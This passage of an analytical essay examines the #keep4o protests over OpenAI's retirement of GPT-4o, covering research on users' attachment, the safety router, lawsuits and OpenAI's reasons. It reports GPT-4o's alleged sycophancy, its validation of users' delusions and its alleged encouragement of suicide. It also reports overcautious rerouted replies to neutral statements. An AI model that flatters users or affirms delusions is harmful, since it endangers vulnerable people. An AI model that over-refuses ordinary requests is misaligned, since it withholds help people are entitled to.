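Six months later, the campaign cited Lai's results in its press release as proof that the uprising was "mathematically predictable". It took the risk ratio to mean that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance. But Lai compared the wording of posts by people who were already protesting, so the ratio can't show what makes someone join.

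### Why they protested instead of leaving

Dissatisfied customers can usually go elsewhere, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit. He contrasted this with voice, which means staying and complaining in the hope of changing what the organisation does. People tend to choose voice when they would lose a lot by leaving.

Lai argues that GPT-4o's users found it too hard to leave ChatGPT, partly because many had organised their work or studies around it. Those with companions also tended to regard the companion and the model as inseparable. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote of their companion. Someone who believes this cannot take Rui to a competitor, and can get him back only by persuading OpenAI to restore the model.

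Lin (2025), a doctoral student in religious studies at Heidelberg, studied posts on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu for a short ethnography, *Your 5 is Not My 4o*. Lin argues that users valued a particular GPT-4o that months of daily conversation had made personal, so even a fresh copy of the same model would not have replaced it. If so, they needed both the model and the shared history, which only ChatGPT could offer together. This would explain why the API was a poor substitute, since it still provided GPT-4o but without their old conversations or ChatGPT's memory of them.

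Lai overstates the case, though, by calling exit "foreclosed", because subscribers could cancel and some threatened to. Such a threat combines exit with voice, since a company has more reason to listen to complaints from customers who may stop paying. The campaign made this threat openly in a February 2026 press release, giving OpenAI until the night before the second retirement to meet its demands and promising a worldwide wave of cancellations if it did not.

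Lai also notes that few of the posts were about moving to another service. But people who had moved to Google's Gemini, for example, had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so the posts can't show how many users left.

### Eight months of demands

Lai's sample ends on 14 August 2025. Wu's runs from 1 August 2025 to 31 March 2026 and contains 61,846 posts in 38 languages, excluding replies and reposts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, set aside posts that made no sense on their own and classified the remaining 57,419 by main theme, reasons for keeping GPT-4o and demands.

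About 40% of these posts gave an explicit reason, and each post could count towards two reasons. Of the posts with a reason, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's manner or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A quarter appealed to wider values, such as accessibility for disabled people. Only 11% cited practical help and a history of working together, the least common of the main reasons.

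Nearly half of the posts (27,560) contained a specific demand. The table shows the share of these posts that contained each demand. The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could contain up to three.

| Demand | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 12,748 | 46% |
| Restore or maintain access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to how the model behaves | 5,746 | 21% |
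| Give users control over which model they use | 5,463 | 20% |
| Stop stigmatising users and their relationships with AI | 3,563 | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 3,371 | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 3,203 | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term or for independent use | 976 | 4% |
| Compensate users or provide other redress | 311 | 1% |

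More posts demanded accountability than access, which is surprising given the campaign's name. This is at least partly because Wu did not count hashtags as demands, even though every post in the sample had one calling for OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. If someone attacked the company's secrecy and ended with #keep4o, Wu would have counted the post only as a demand for accountability. The result is therefore good evidence that campaigners wanted more than access, but not that they cared less about access than accountability.

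Posting peaked around the second retirement. By then, users had accumulated months of further complaints about OpenAI's conduct, including its rerouting of some conversations and its assurances about the model's future. So the table mostly describes a campaign with a long list of grievances, and people who protested in the days after the first removal may have had simpler demands.

Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives, including other companies' models and continued use through the API. This fits Lai's account of people who saw no alternative, though those who had found one would mostly have stopped posting. More than a quarter of the posters who gave a reason complained that nothing available was an adequate substitute.

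Wu has not finished checking how reliable the coding is. So far, one person has independently coded the reasons in 200 posts, and Wu compared the results with the majority vote of five language models. Agreement on the six main reasons was moderate to good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 to 0.80 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Nobody has yet tested the coding of themes or demands in this way. The gap between accountability and access is only 1,135 posts, so a modest bias in GPT-4o mini's coding could reverse their order, but it could hardly make compensation, at 1%, a leading demand.

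### Attachment in Japanese and English posts

Attachment to the model seems to have been more common in Japanese protests than in English ones. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all from X. Naito counted a post as showing attachment if it described the model as something like a person close to the user, such as a trusted partner. By this definition, 58 of the Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the English ones (38%) showed attachment. More of the English posts than the Japanese ones were insults, criticism of OpenAI's conduct, or jokes and memes that fitted no category.

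Naito attributes the difference to culture, drawing on the theory that people in East Asia tend to define themselves through their relationships and people in the West more as separate individuals. Culture may be part of the explanation, but the posts were not a random sample in either language, and searches for terms such as "4o" may have found different kinds of users in each.

The coding rules also favoured the result. Naito put ambiguous posts into whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, and observed that posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. Naito and GPT-5, the second coder, agreed on 123 of the 150 posts (82%). The kappa of 0.82 that Naito reports must be too high, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and a value of about 0.7 is more likely. The gap between the languages is so wide that it would probably remain under stricter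 coding, but its exact size is unreliable.

Naito concludes from the episode that once users are attached to a model, changes made for safety reasons become "politically or commercially costly", so developers and regulators have a limited time in which they can still act easily. This bears directly on the switch-off objection, but the 150 posts do not test it. OpenAI's stated reason for withdrawing GPT-4o in August 2025 was a simpler product, not safety, and Naito measured neither the cost to the company nor anyone's willingness to accept a safety measure.

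Other cases provide stronger evidence that some attached users resist safety measures. Replika changed its chatbot in 2023 after a regulator raised concerns about minors, then restored the old version for earlier customers after they protested. In Wu's sample, a fifth of the posts that made a demand opposed changes to how the model behaved, a category that includes safety mechanisms. Neither case shows how often such resistance succeeds. Naito's own advice is to introduce changes in stages and let the old and new models overlap for a while, which assumes that a company can reduce resistance.

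### Who was posting

People who were happy with GPT-5, or who never noticed the change, had no reason to post under #keep4o, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users depended on GPT-4o or minded losing it. They also give more weight to the few campaigners who posted far more than the rest. In Lai's sample, one account posted 79 times in nine days, while more than half posted only once. The accounts Wu studied averaged about ten posts each.

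The posters were also writing for an audience. About 40% of Lai's sample were replies to other accounts, and 39% of those replies went to Altman. Someone pleading with the head of a company has good reason to describe their loss in the strongest terms, even if the loss is real. Others may have understated their loss, talking about rights because they expected ridicule for talking about love. Some posts may not have been written by people. Naito removed posts that looked AI-generated, but Lai kept posts from automated accounts.

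The timing of the posts also limits what the samples can show about OpenAI's reversal. Altman promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back, and six of the nine days Lai covered came after that. Posts from those six days may have influenced how fully OpenAI restored the model, but not its decision to bring it back.

The studies are more useful for showing what people complained about. Lai and Wu used different methods and samples of very different sizes, but both found the same mixture of attachment, practical reliance and anger at OpenAI's behavior. A description of the campaign that omits any of these misrepresents many of its participants.

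### The reply to being called lonely or deluded

Critics often mentioned only the protesters' attachment to GPT-4o. Lin found defenders of GPT-5 on Reddit who described the protesters as "people so lonely and unloved they turn to AI for companionship", or as people who used ChatGPT only to chat, not for real work. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT*, published on the day of the second retirement, called them "the saddest people you know". In more careful language, Keeman and Keeman wrote that research on companion apps supports interpreting Keep4o as grief caused by attachment, and "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

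Many users reply that they know what they are talking to. The link blog skybrian-links quotes a February 2026 report by The Guardian on six people who said their GPT-4o companions had improved their lives. Some wondered whether an AI could be sentient, but all acknowledged that the bots were not real in the flesh-and-blood sense. They said they were not delusional, and asked the newspaper not to print their full names because of the stigma. The Boston Globe (2025) profiled Lonnie DiNello, who has a family of AI companions, including a digital son. She knows many people would call her delusional and allows that the love her companions express may be "just code", but it is no less real to her.

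Others object that the critics overlook the practical help GPT-4o gave, especially to disabled people. The Star (2026) describes a woman with severe dyslexia who used it to read labels in shops. Another woman in the article finds everyday noises overwhelming, and GPT-4o helped her calm down by making her laugh. Autistic users told the newspaper that they could talk to GPT-4o at length about their favourite subjects without boring their friends. Lin quotes a neurodivergent Reddit user who valued having a space that adapted to their brain, when they usually had to do the adapting.

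A third reply accuses OpenAI in return. The petition *Destigmatize “AI Psychosis” Narrative & Delegitimize Its Moral Panic* alleges that OpenAI could no longer afford to run GPT-4o, presented a cost-cutting measure as a moral one, and then treated people's grief as mental illness. The press release adds that OpenAI had encouraged companionship when it launched the model. On launch day in May 2024, Altman posted "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI.

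These replies refute the cruder descriptions. Six interviews can't establish how common delusion is, but they show that a person can love a chatbot without being mistaken about what it is. Keeman and Keeman also draw too sharp a contrast between grief and rational assessment, since someone can mourn a model and still judge correctly that its replacement does a particular job worse. Many posts in Wu's sample gave reasons of this kind.

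It is harder to establish that GPT-4o was good for the people who depended on it. The campaign's press release cites a community-run survey of 604 people, in which 75% said that the model had increased their connections with other people and only 1% reported worse social outcomes. Among those who used it as an accessibility aid, 47% said that their therapists viewed this favourably. Users reported all of this themselves, including their therapists' views, while they were fighting to keep the model. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, whose participants were not campaigning to keep a model, heavier users ended up lonelier, though the chatbot may not have been the cause.

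Ursie Hart collected testimony from 160 people who used GPT-4o as a companion or an accessibility tool. She told The Star that she had since got out of a bad situation, made friends and reconnected with her family, and that she was extremely worried about many of the others.

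## The harms attributed to GPT-4o and the rerouting of sensitive conversations

While campaigners were asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, other people wanted it gone because they thought it was dangerous to some users. One of them, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts on X as "roon", wrote on 6 November 2025 that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", according to Wu. A model is "insufficiently aligned" when its behaviour departs too far from what its developers intended or from what is good for people. Roon's view bears on the switch-off objection, because users' resistance to losing a model matters most when there is a safety reason to remove it.

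Some of the first signs of trouble reached OpenAI before the sycophantic update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days, so the update can't have caused them. In March, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them, according to a New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries that Khaleej Times (2025) republished.

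Around the time of the GPT-5 launch, two newspapers published evidence of delusions among ChatGPT users, and Platformer summarised both reports. The Wall Street Journal analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online since May 2023 and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional or otherworldly claims to people who appeared to believe them. The chatbot often assured these people that they weren't crazy. The New York Times studied 300 hours of conversation between ChatGPT and a man who was convinced for a time that he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation thought the man seemed to be having a manic episode with psychotic features, which ChatGPT never pointed out.

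Dozens of cases in 96,000 conversations is a small share, but it is a poor measure of how common delusion was among all users, because people choose which conversations to post. Some of the conversations also predate GPT-4o's release. Still, the reports show that ChatGPT could go along with a delusion for a very long time without challenging it.

### What OpenAI admitted and measured

On 4 August 2025, three days before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that there had been instances where the model "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It called these instances rare, said it was developing tools to detect distress, and began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions.

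The post did not propose withdrawing GPT-4o, and when OpenAI did withdraw it, the company said it wanted to simplify the product. Four days after the admission, Altman promised to restore the model for subscribers. OpenAI evidently thought GPT-4o was safe enough to keep selling, even though it had just described a weakness that could be serious for the people most attached to the model.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. It also claimed meaningful improvements in sycophancy and unhealthy emotional reliance, but gave no figures for either. Without knowing how often GPT-4o gave a bad response, readers can't tell how many people the improvement would have helped. A reduction of that size could also leave almost three quarters of the bad responses.

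According to the same post, ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could degrade in long ones. The model might correctly direct someone to a crisis line when they first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules after many more messages. This weakness matters especially for people who treat a chatbot as a companion, because their long conversations could leave them less protected.

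The clinicians' October comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o covered more than emotional reliance. OpenAI also ran an automated test comparing the updated GPT-5 with the 15 August version. The table gives the results OpenAI reported.

| Type of conversation | Reduction in undesired answers, October GPT-5 against GPT-4o (clinicians) | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard, August GPT-5 (automated) | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard, October GPT-5 (automated) |
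|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' results are the best evidence that OpenAI eventually had a safer model than GPT-4o. But they don't reflect the change users experienced in August, because the August version of GPT-5 did far worse on the automated tests than its successor. Half of the August version's answers on emotional reliance fell short of OpenAI's standard. That month, The Star's opinion article *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* (2025) argued that GPT-5 might sound more robotic but would keep up the illusion of companionship unless it reminded users that it was a bot.

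The October figures also have limitations. OpenAI was assessing its own products against its own standard, and pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new automated tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Such tests are useful for finding faults, but they favour whichever model comes next, and they produce much higher error rates than ordinary use. Keeman and Keeman's comparison, done outside OpenAI, also found the newer models better at recognising a user in danger.

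### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide earlier that year, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his death. GPT-4o was the default model at the time. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be responsible for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care, whereas in a negligence claim the plaintiff has to prove carelessness.

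The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs name GPT-4o specifically and allege that OpenAI knowingly released it too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

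The suit over the death of Amaurie Lacey, 17, alleges that he turned to ChatGPT for help, and that it caused addiction and depression and eventually advised him on ending his life. When Zane Shamblin indicated that he was about to kill himself, ChatGPT allegedly responded with an approving farewell. Alan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, survived. He alleges that ChatGPT had been a useful "resource tool" for more than two years when it changed without warning and drew him into delusions, although he had no history of mental illness. Either a model update or the weakening of safeguards as a conversation grows longer could explain such a change.

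OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), it asked people to reserve judgement, saying that the first filings in such cases often leave out relevant facts. It has since argued in court that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court accepts this, the families will have to rely on claims such as negligence instead of strict product liability.

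The families' lawyers reply that OpenAI made design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, that count as product defects. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) says a central question in the litigation is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

Causation may be even harder to settle. A transcript can show what ChatGPT wrote to someone, but not what would have happened if it had written something else. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026), Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, expects OpenAI and other developers to argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. He compares this to the long debate over whether cannabis causes psychosis. He also expects the developers to blame users who pushed past a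 chatbot's guardrails.

Some plaintiffs were already ill. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. The dispute is over whether the chatbot worsened an existing condition. This is a more modest claim than that it drove a healthy person to psychosis, but it is still serious because many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users are certainly ill.

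The litigation grew quickly during 2026. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases so that one judge would handle them together. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers all seven of the November suits. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him.

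In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the suit should not go ahead alongside a separate one in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling did not settle whether OpenAI was to blame. In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn.

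Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), these eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They cite some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. The complaints also cover children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes, so only part of them concerns the kind of harm people attribute to GPT-4o.

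If the allegations in one of the newest private suits are true, the danger appears not to have ended with GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations he had not asked for, and that he began to express suicidal thoughts to it in late March. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so a later model must have written the replies he received then. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects the case to join the coordinated proceeding, though it describes that proceeding as being about GPT-4o's design and deployment.

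KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December 2026 that the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. Their claims about what GPT-4o did to their relatives therefore remain allegations.

### How OpenAI rerouted messages away from GPT-4o

OpenAI had begun to limit GPT-4o in another way while the model was still available. On 2 September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". These would include conversations in which its system detected "signs of acute distress". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

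The router that OpenAI had introduced with GPT-5 could now override a user's choice in the model picker. If a user chose GPT-4o and the system classified one of their messages as sensitive, a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 would answer that message. GPT-4o could then answer the next one, with no notice in the conversation that the model had changed.

Users discovered the switching in late September, when some examined the technical data that accompanied ChatGPT's answers, which included the name of the model that wrote each one. They found "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had never documented. On 27 September Turley confirmed on X that OpenAI was testing a "new safety routing system". He said that it worked message by message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

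Turley also said that the system might reroute conversations that touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this was much broader than acute distress, and it could include much of what people discuss with a companion.

In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, one user, Lex (2025), examined 48 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona named Nexus to find out what triggered the rerouting. A plain request to distil the last reply stayed with the chosen model, but a similar request that began "That's amazing, Nexus" went to the safety model. So did a question about how Nexus's view differed from the language model's. Lex concluded that the router reacted to any sign of a personal relationship, whether or not the user was in distress.

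The examples show that the router sometimes intercepted harmless messages, but they come from one user with one persona, so they can't establish how often this happened to most people. Lex was also testing GPT-5, not GPT-4o. The two requests came at different points in the conversation, so something other than the friendly wording may have triggered the switch.

### The second wave of protest

Subscribers were angry that they could not turn the router off. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and said the model picker was now "basically UI theater". The Decoder reported that neurodivergent people and people under stress, who had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or manage daily life, got overcautious responses to neutral statements and found it harder to use. One of them called the rerouting discrimination. BusinessGhana's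 *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* notes that other users, and many experts, welcomed the new safety features.

Rerouting left GPT-4o available for tasks such as recipes and essays, but OpenAI withheld it from the conversations in which it seemed most likely to do harm. This would have made little difference to people who used the model mainly for work, but those who regarded it as a partner lost it at the moments they most wanted it, since those were likely to be emotional. This explains why people protested so strongly about a model they could still select.

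It is unclear how much rerouting helped. Sending a person in crisis to a model that handles crises better should reduce the risk, and the clinicians' ratings suggest that OpenAI had such a model by October. But that month the company listed rerouting as one of several changes, along with better training and easier access to crisis lines, and did not report the effect of rerouting alone. It also did not say how many harmless messages the router redirected.

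The loss of trust is easier to see. The accusation of secrecy is only partly fair, because OpenAI had announced the plan weeks earlier and said it would override users' choice of model. However, OpenAI didn't tell users when the rerouting began, and it rerouted a wider range of conversations than its example had suggested. Altman had also promised in August to make it clearer which model was answering, but users now had to ask the chatbot. Lex added that by giving acute distress as its main reason, OpenAI was implicitly treating everyone it rerouted as a possible crisis case.

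OpenAI did not give way this time. A month after Turley's statement, it was still presenting the rerouting as one of its safety improvements.

### Weighing benefit against harm

Many users thought OpenAI was protecting them from something that had helped them. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, which Platformer quoted in August 2025, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods" of their life. The upvotes don't confirm this account, and some readers must have upvoted the post for its attack on OpenAI. Even so, some of the users who said GPT-4o had helped them may have been right.

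Losing the model could also do harm. Wu cites research by Luo that describes withdrawing an AI model as a form of dispossession. It disrupts established relationships and patterns of use, according to Luo, and existing law does little to address it. Some of the forum posts De Freitas studied after the August removal mentioned poor mental health along with the loss. Users who depend heavily on a model may be the most at risk from its flattery and also the most hurt by its sudden disappearance. Evidence that GPT-4o was dangerous is therefore a reason to withdraw it, but not necessarily overnight. An abrupt removal makes sense only if it prevents worse harm in the meantime than it causes.

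GPT-4o should be compared with its replacement, because most users would have gone on talking to some chatbot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800,000 people prefer GPT-4o, and that for one in 100,000 of them it leads to a death that GPT-5 would have prevented. Keeping the model would then lead to eight more deaths. Most people would probably not accept that for a warmer tone, though they might hesitate if GPT-4o also prevented several deaths among lonely users whom GPT-5 could not help. The real numbers are unknown. The lawsuits include only cases that reached a lawyer, and the campaign's survey of satisfied users could not include anyone who had died, so neither is a sound basis for estimating them.

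## Why the retirement of February 2026 held when the first had not

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o in August 2025 because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative ideation to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said it had since used their feedback to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2, "with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o ...".

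OpenAI kept to the date, as Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* confirmed. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* describes one exception, for organisations on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. They could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular purpose).

The second retirement set off more protest than the first. Wu found that posting under #keep4o rose rapidly after the January announcement and peaked around 13 February, at the highest level of the eight months studied. Wu charts the posts but gives no totals for the two peaks, so the size of the difference is unclear. OpenAI had given in to the first protest within about a day, but it did not reverse the second retirement.

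### How many people 0.1% was

OpenAI did not say which users it was counting. The most natural reading is that one in a thousand of the people who used ChatGPT on a given day chose GPT-4o. Converting that share into a number of people requires a count of daily users, and published estimates differ widely. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses an estimate of 100 million. Aigazine's *ChatGPT reaches 256.79M daily users* reports a count for 9 February by the analytics firm Similarweb, which included only people using phones. If OpenAI meant weekly users, the total is more than 900 million, as reported in its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

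| Users counted | Total | 0.1% of the total | Share of 59 million paying users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users, Fortune's estimate | 100 million | 100,000 | 0.17% |
| Daily users on phones, Similarweb's estimate | 257 million | 257,000 | 0.44% |
| Weekly users, OpenAI's figure | 900 million | 900,000 | 1.5% |

The middle row is probably closest. The estimate of 100 million looks too low because it is less than half of Similarweb's count for phones alone. The weekly figure is too high if OpenAI was counting daily users. A few hundred thousand people a day is a reasonable guess.

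The share among those who could choose GPT-4o must have been higher than 0.1%. According to a Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, the model was available only to users paying at least $20 a month. OpenAI's calculation included free users in the total, but none of them could count towards the 0.1%. The share among paying users is therefore 0.1% divided by the proportion of users who pay.

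On a typical day, probably between one in 230 and one in 65 of the paying users who opened ChatGPT chose GPT-4o. In late February, OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, about 59 million in all, or 6.6% of its weekly users. If paying users were also 6.6% of daily users, the 0.1% of daily users who chose GPT-4o would be 1.5% of the paying users active that day. Paying users are probably more active than free ones, which would lower that share. But even if all 59 million had opened ChatGPT every day, 257,000 GPT-4o users would be 0.44% of them. The calculation should also exclude any subscribers on plans cheaper than $20, which would raise the share.

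Campaigners had another objection to the 0.1% figure. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a petition which argued that ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically for months, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand. To Vima supports this, reporting that subscribers had to select the model in a submenu for each new chat. On most days, OpenAI's daily figure would also have left out anyone who talked to GPT-4o only at weekends. The figure is good evidence that few people used the model, but more than 0.1% of users would have missed it.

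### What had changed since August

Seven differences between the two retirements might explain why OpenAI did not reverse the second. Most of the differences are well documented, but their influence on the decision often is not.

| Factor | August 2025 | February 2026 | Evidence that it influenced the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None for free and Plus users | 15 days | Inferred |
| Users affected | Most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users | 0.1% of users a day, nearly all paying | OpenAI gave it as a reason |
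| Substitute | GPT-5, with a broken router on the first day | GPT-5.2, with controls for warmth | OpenAI gave it as a reason |
| Cancelled subscriptions | Threats, number unknown | Threats, number unknown | Inferred |
| Cost of running GPT-4o | Not published | Not published | OpenAI alluded to it |
| Legal exposure | No lawsuit yet from the Raine family | About a dozen suits before one judge | Inferred, though insiders cited harm to users |
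| Press attention | Mostly about a botched launch | Often about deaths and lawsuits | Inferred |

The clearest difference is that the second retirement affected fewer users. In August 2025 OpenAI removed the model that most people used in ChatGPT. By February most of them had been using other models for six months, and only those who had deliberately gone back to GPT-4o would lose it.

OpenAI also had a better substitute by February 2026. In its announcement, it pointed to a "Friendly" style and to controls for warmth and enthusiasm, none of which was available when it first retired GPT-4o on 7 August. These options may not have satisfied people who loved GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that these users found it harder to connect with GPT-5.2, partly because of guardrails meant to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed. OpenAI also promised in the announcement to work on "unnecessary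 refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", so it evidently considered the replacement unfinished. It then retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had improved with these users' feedback, on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

The fifteen days' notice removed the campaigners' most widely shared grievance, the lack of warning, which Altman had admitted in August was a mistake. It did not calm the protest, and may have given them time to organise it. According to To Vima, staff had also discussed how to break the news respectfully, because they expected some users to be upset. Even so, one user told TechRadar about a developer who had posted a joke invitation to GPT-4o's "funeral".

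Two weeks' notice was still short by OpenAI's own standards. In November, the company had given developers three months' notice that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o would leave the API. Its published developer policy uses two weeks as an example of the notice OpenAI may give for preview models, which it advises businesses not to rely on.

Cancelled subscriptions were probably a smaller worry for OpenAI than in August. If all 257,000 people in the middle estimate had cancelled a $20 plan, the company would have lost about $5 million a month and one in every 200 of its consumer subscribers. OpenAI expected January and February to be its best two months ever for new subscribers. That forecast does not show how many people left, but any wave of departures was too small to stop the growth.

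In August 2025, OpenAI could not have known that ChatGPT would grow without GPT-4o as its default model. People involved in training GPT-4o told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues credited it with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025, so withdrawing it may well have looked like a threat to growth. By February, the company had seen ChatGPT grow from 700 million to 900 million weekly users in six months with GPT-5 and its successors as the default, according to ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*.

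The cost of running GPT-4o is harder to assess. OpenAI wrote only that retiring models lets it focus on improving the ones most people use, which could refer to staff time, chips or both. An old model can become more expensive per user as its audience shrinks, because the company has to keep some hardware ready however few people use it. But OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for developers after 13 February, so it cannot have freed all of that hardware. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* notes that the newer GPT-5.1 models could handle more text in a given time. This gave OpenAI a reason, though not an urgent one, to move customers off GPT-4o.

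People briefed on the decision told The Wall Street Journal that harm to users was one reason for the retirement, though OpenAI's announcement does not mention it. They said officials explained in internal meetings that OpenAI had found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move users to safer models. These people are anonymous, but their account fits Altman's public remarks. During a livestream in late October, he called GPT-4o "a model that was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised that paying adults would keep access to it, at least for the time being. OpenAI announced the retirement three months later.

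Lawyers for the plaintiffs say their lawsuits pushed OpenAI to act. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody at OpenAI has confirmed it, but the inference is reasonable. On 8 August 2025, when Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, the Raine family had not yet sued. By February 2026, a judge had just brought about a dozen cases together, and Altman had said on record that the model harmed some people. Keeping it on sale could have produced new plaintiffs who would quote him.

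Press coverage had changed similarly. In August, reporters had written mainly about a company that mishandled a launch and ignored its customers. The summary of Harrison Dupré's (2026) Futurism article on the January announcement described GPT-4o as "linked in lawsuits to multiple deaths". Some coverage, including TechRadar's, was sympathetic to the users. But while restoring the model in August had earned OpenAI some credit for listening, doing so again would have led to headlines about the return of a chatbot that families blamed for suicides. There is no evidence that the prospect of such coverage influenced the decision.

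The evidence suggests that OpenAI could ignore protests more easily than before and had more reason to retire GPT-4o, but it does not show which mattered more. If the insiders are right about the meetings, OpenAI might have retired the model even if more people had still been using it.

### Whether the delay reduced dependence

OpenAI's explanation of the August reversal implies that it gave subscribers the time they needed to adapt. They kept GPT-4o for another six months, and by the end nearly all of them had switched to other models. On this view, keeping a model available for a while is a good way to get people to stop using it.

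But the fall to 0.1% could have happened without anyone becoming less dependent. Most people moved to GPT-5 when the default changed, and only subscribers could go back. Those who kept selecting GPT-4o manually were the ones who cared about it most. In that case, the delay separated the attached users from everyone else without weakening their attachment.

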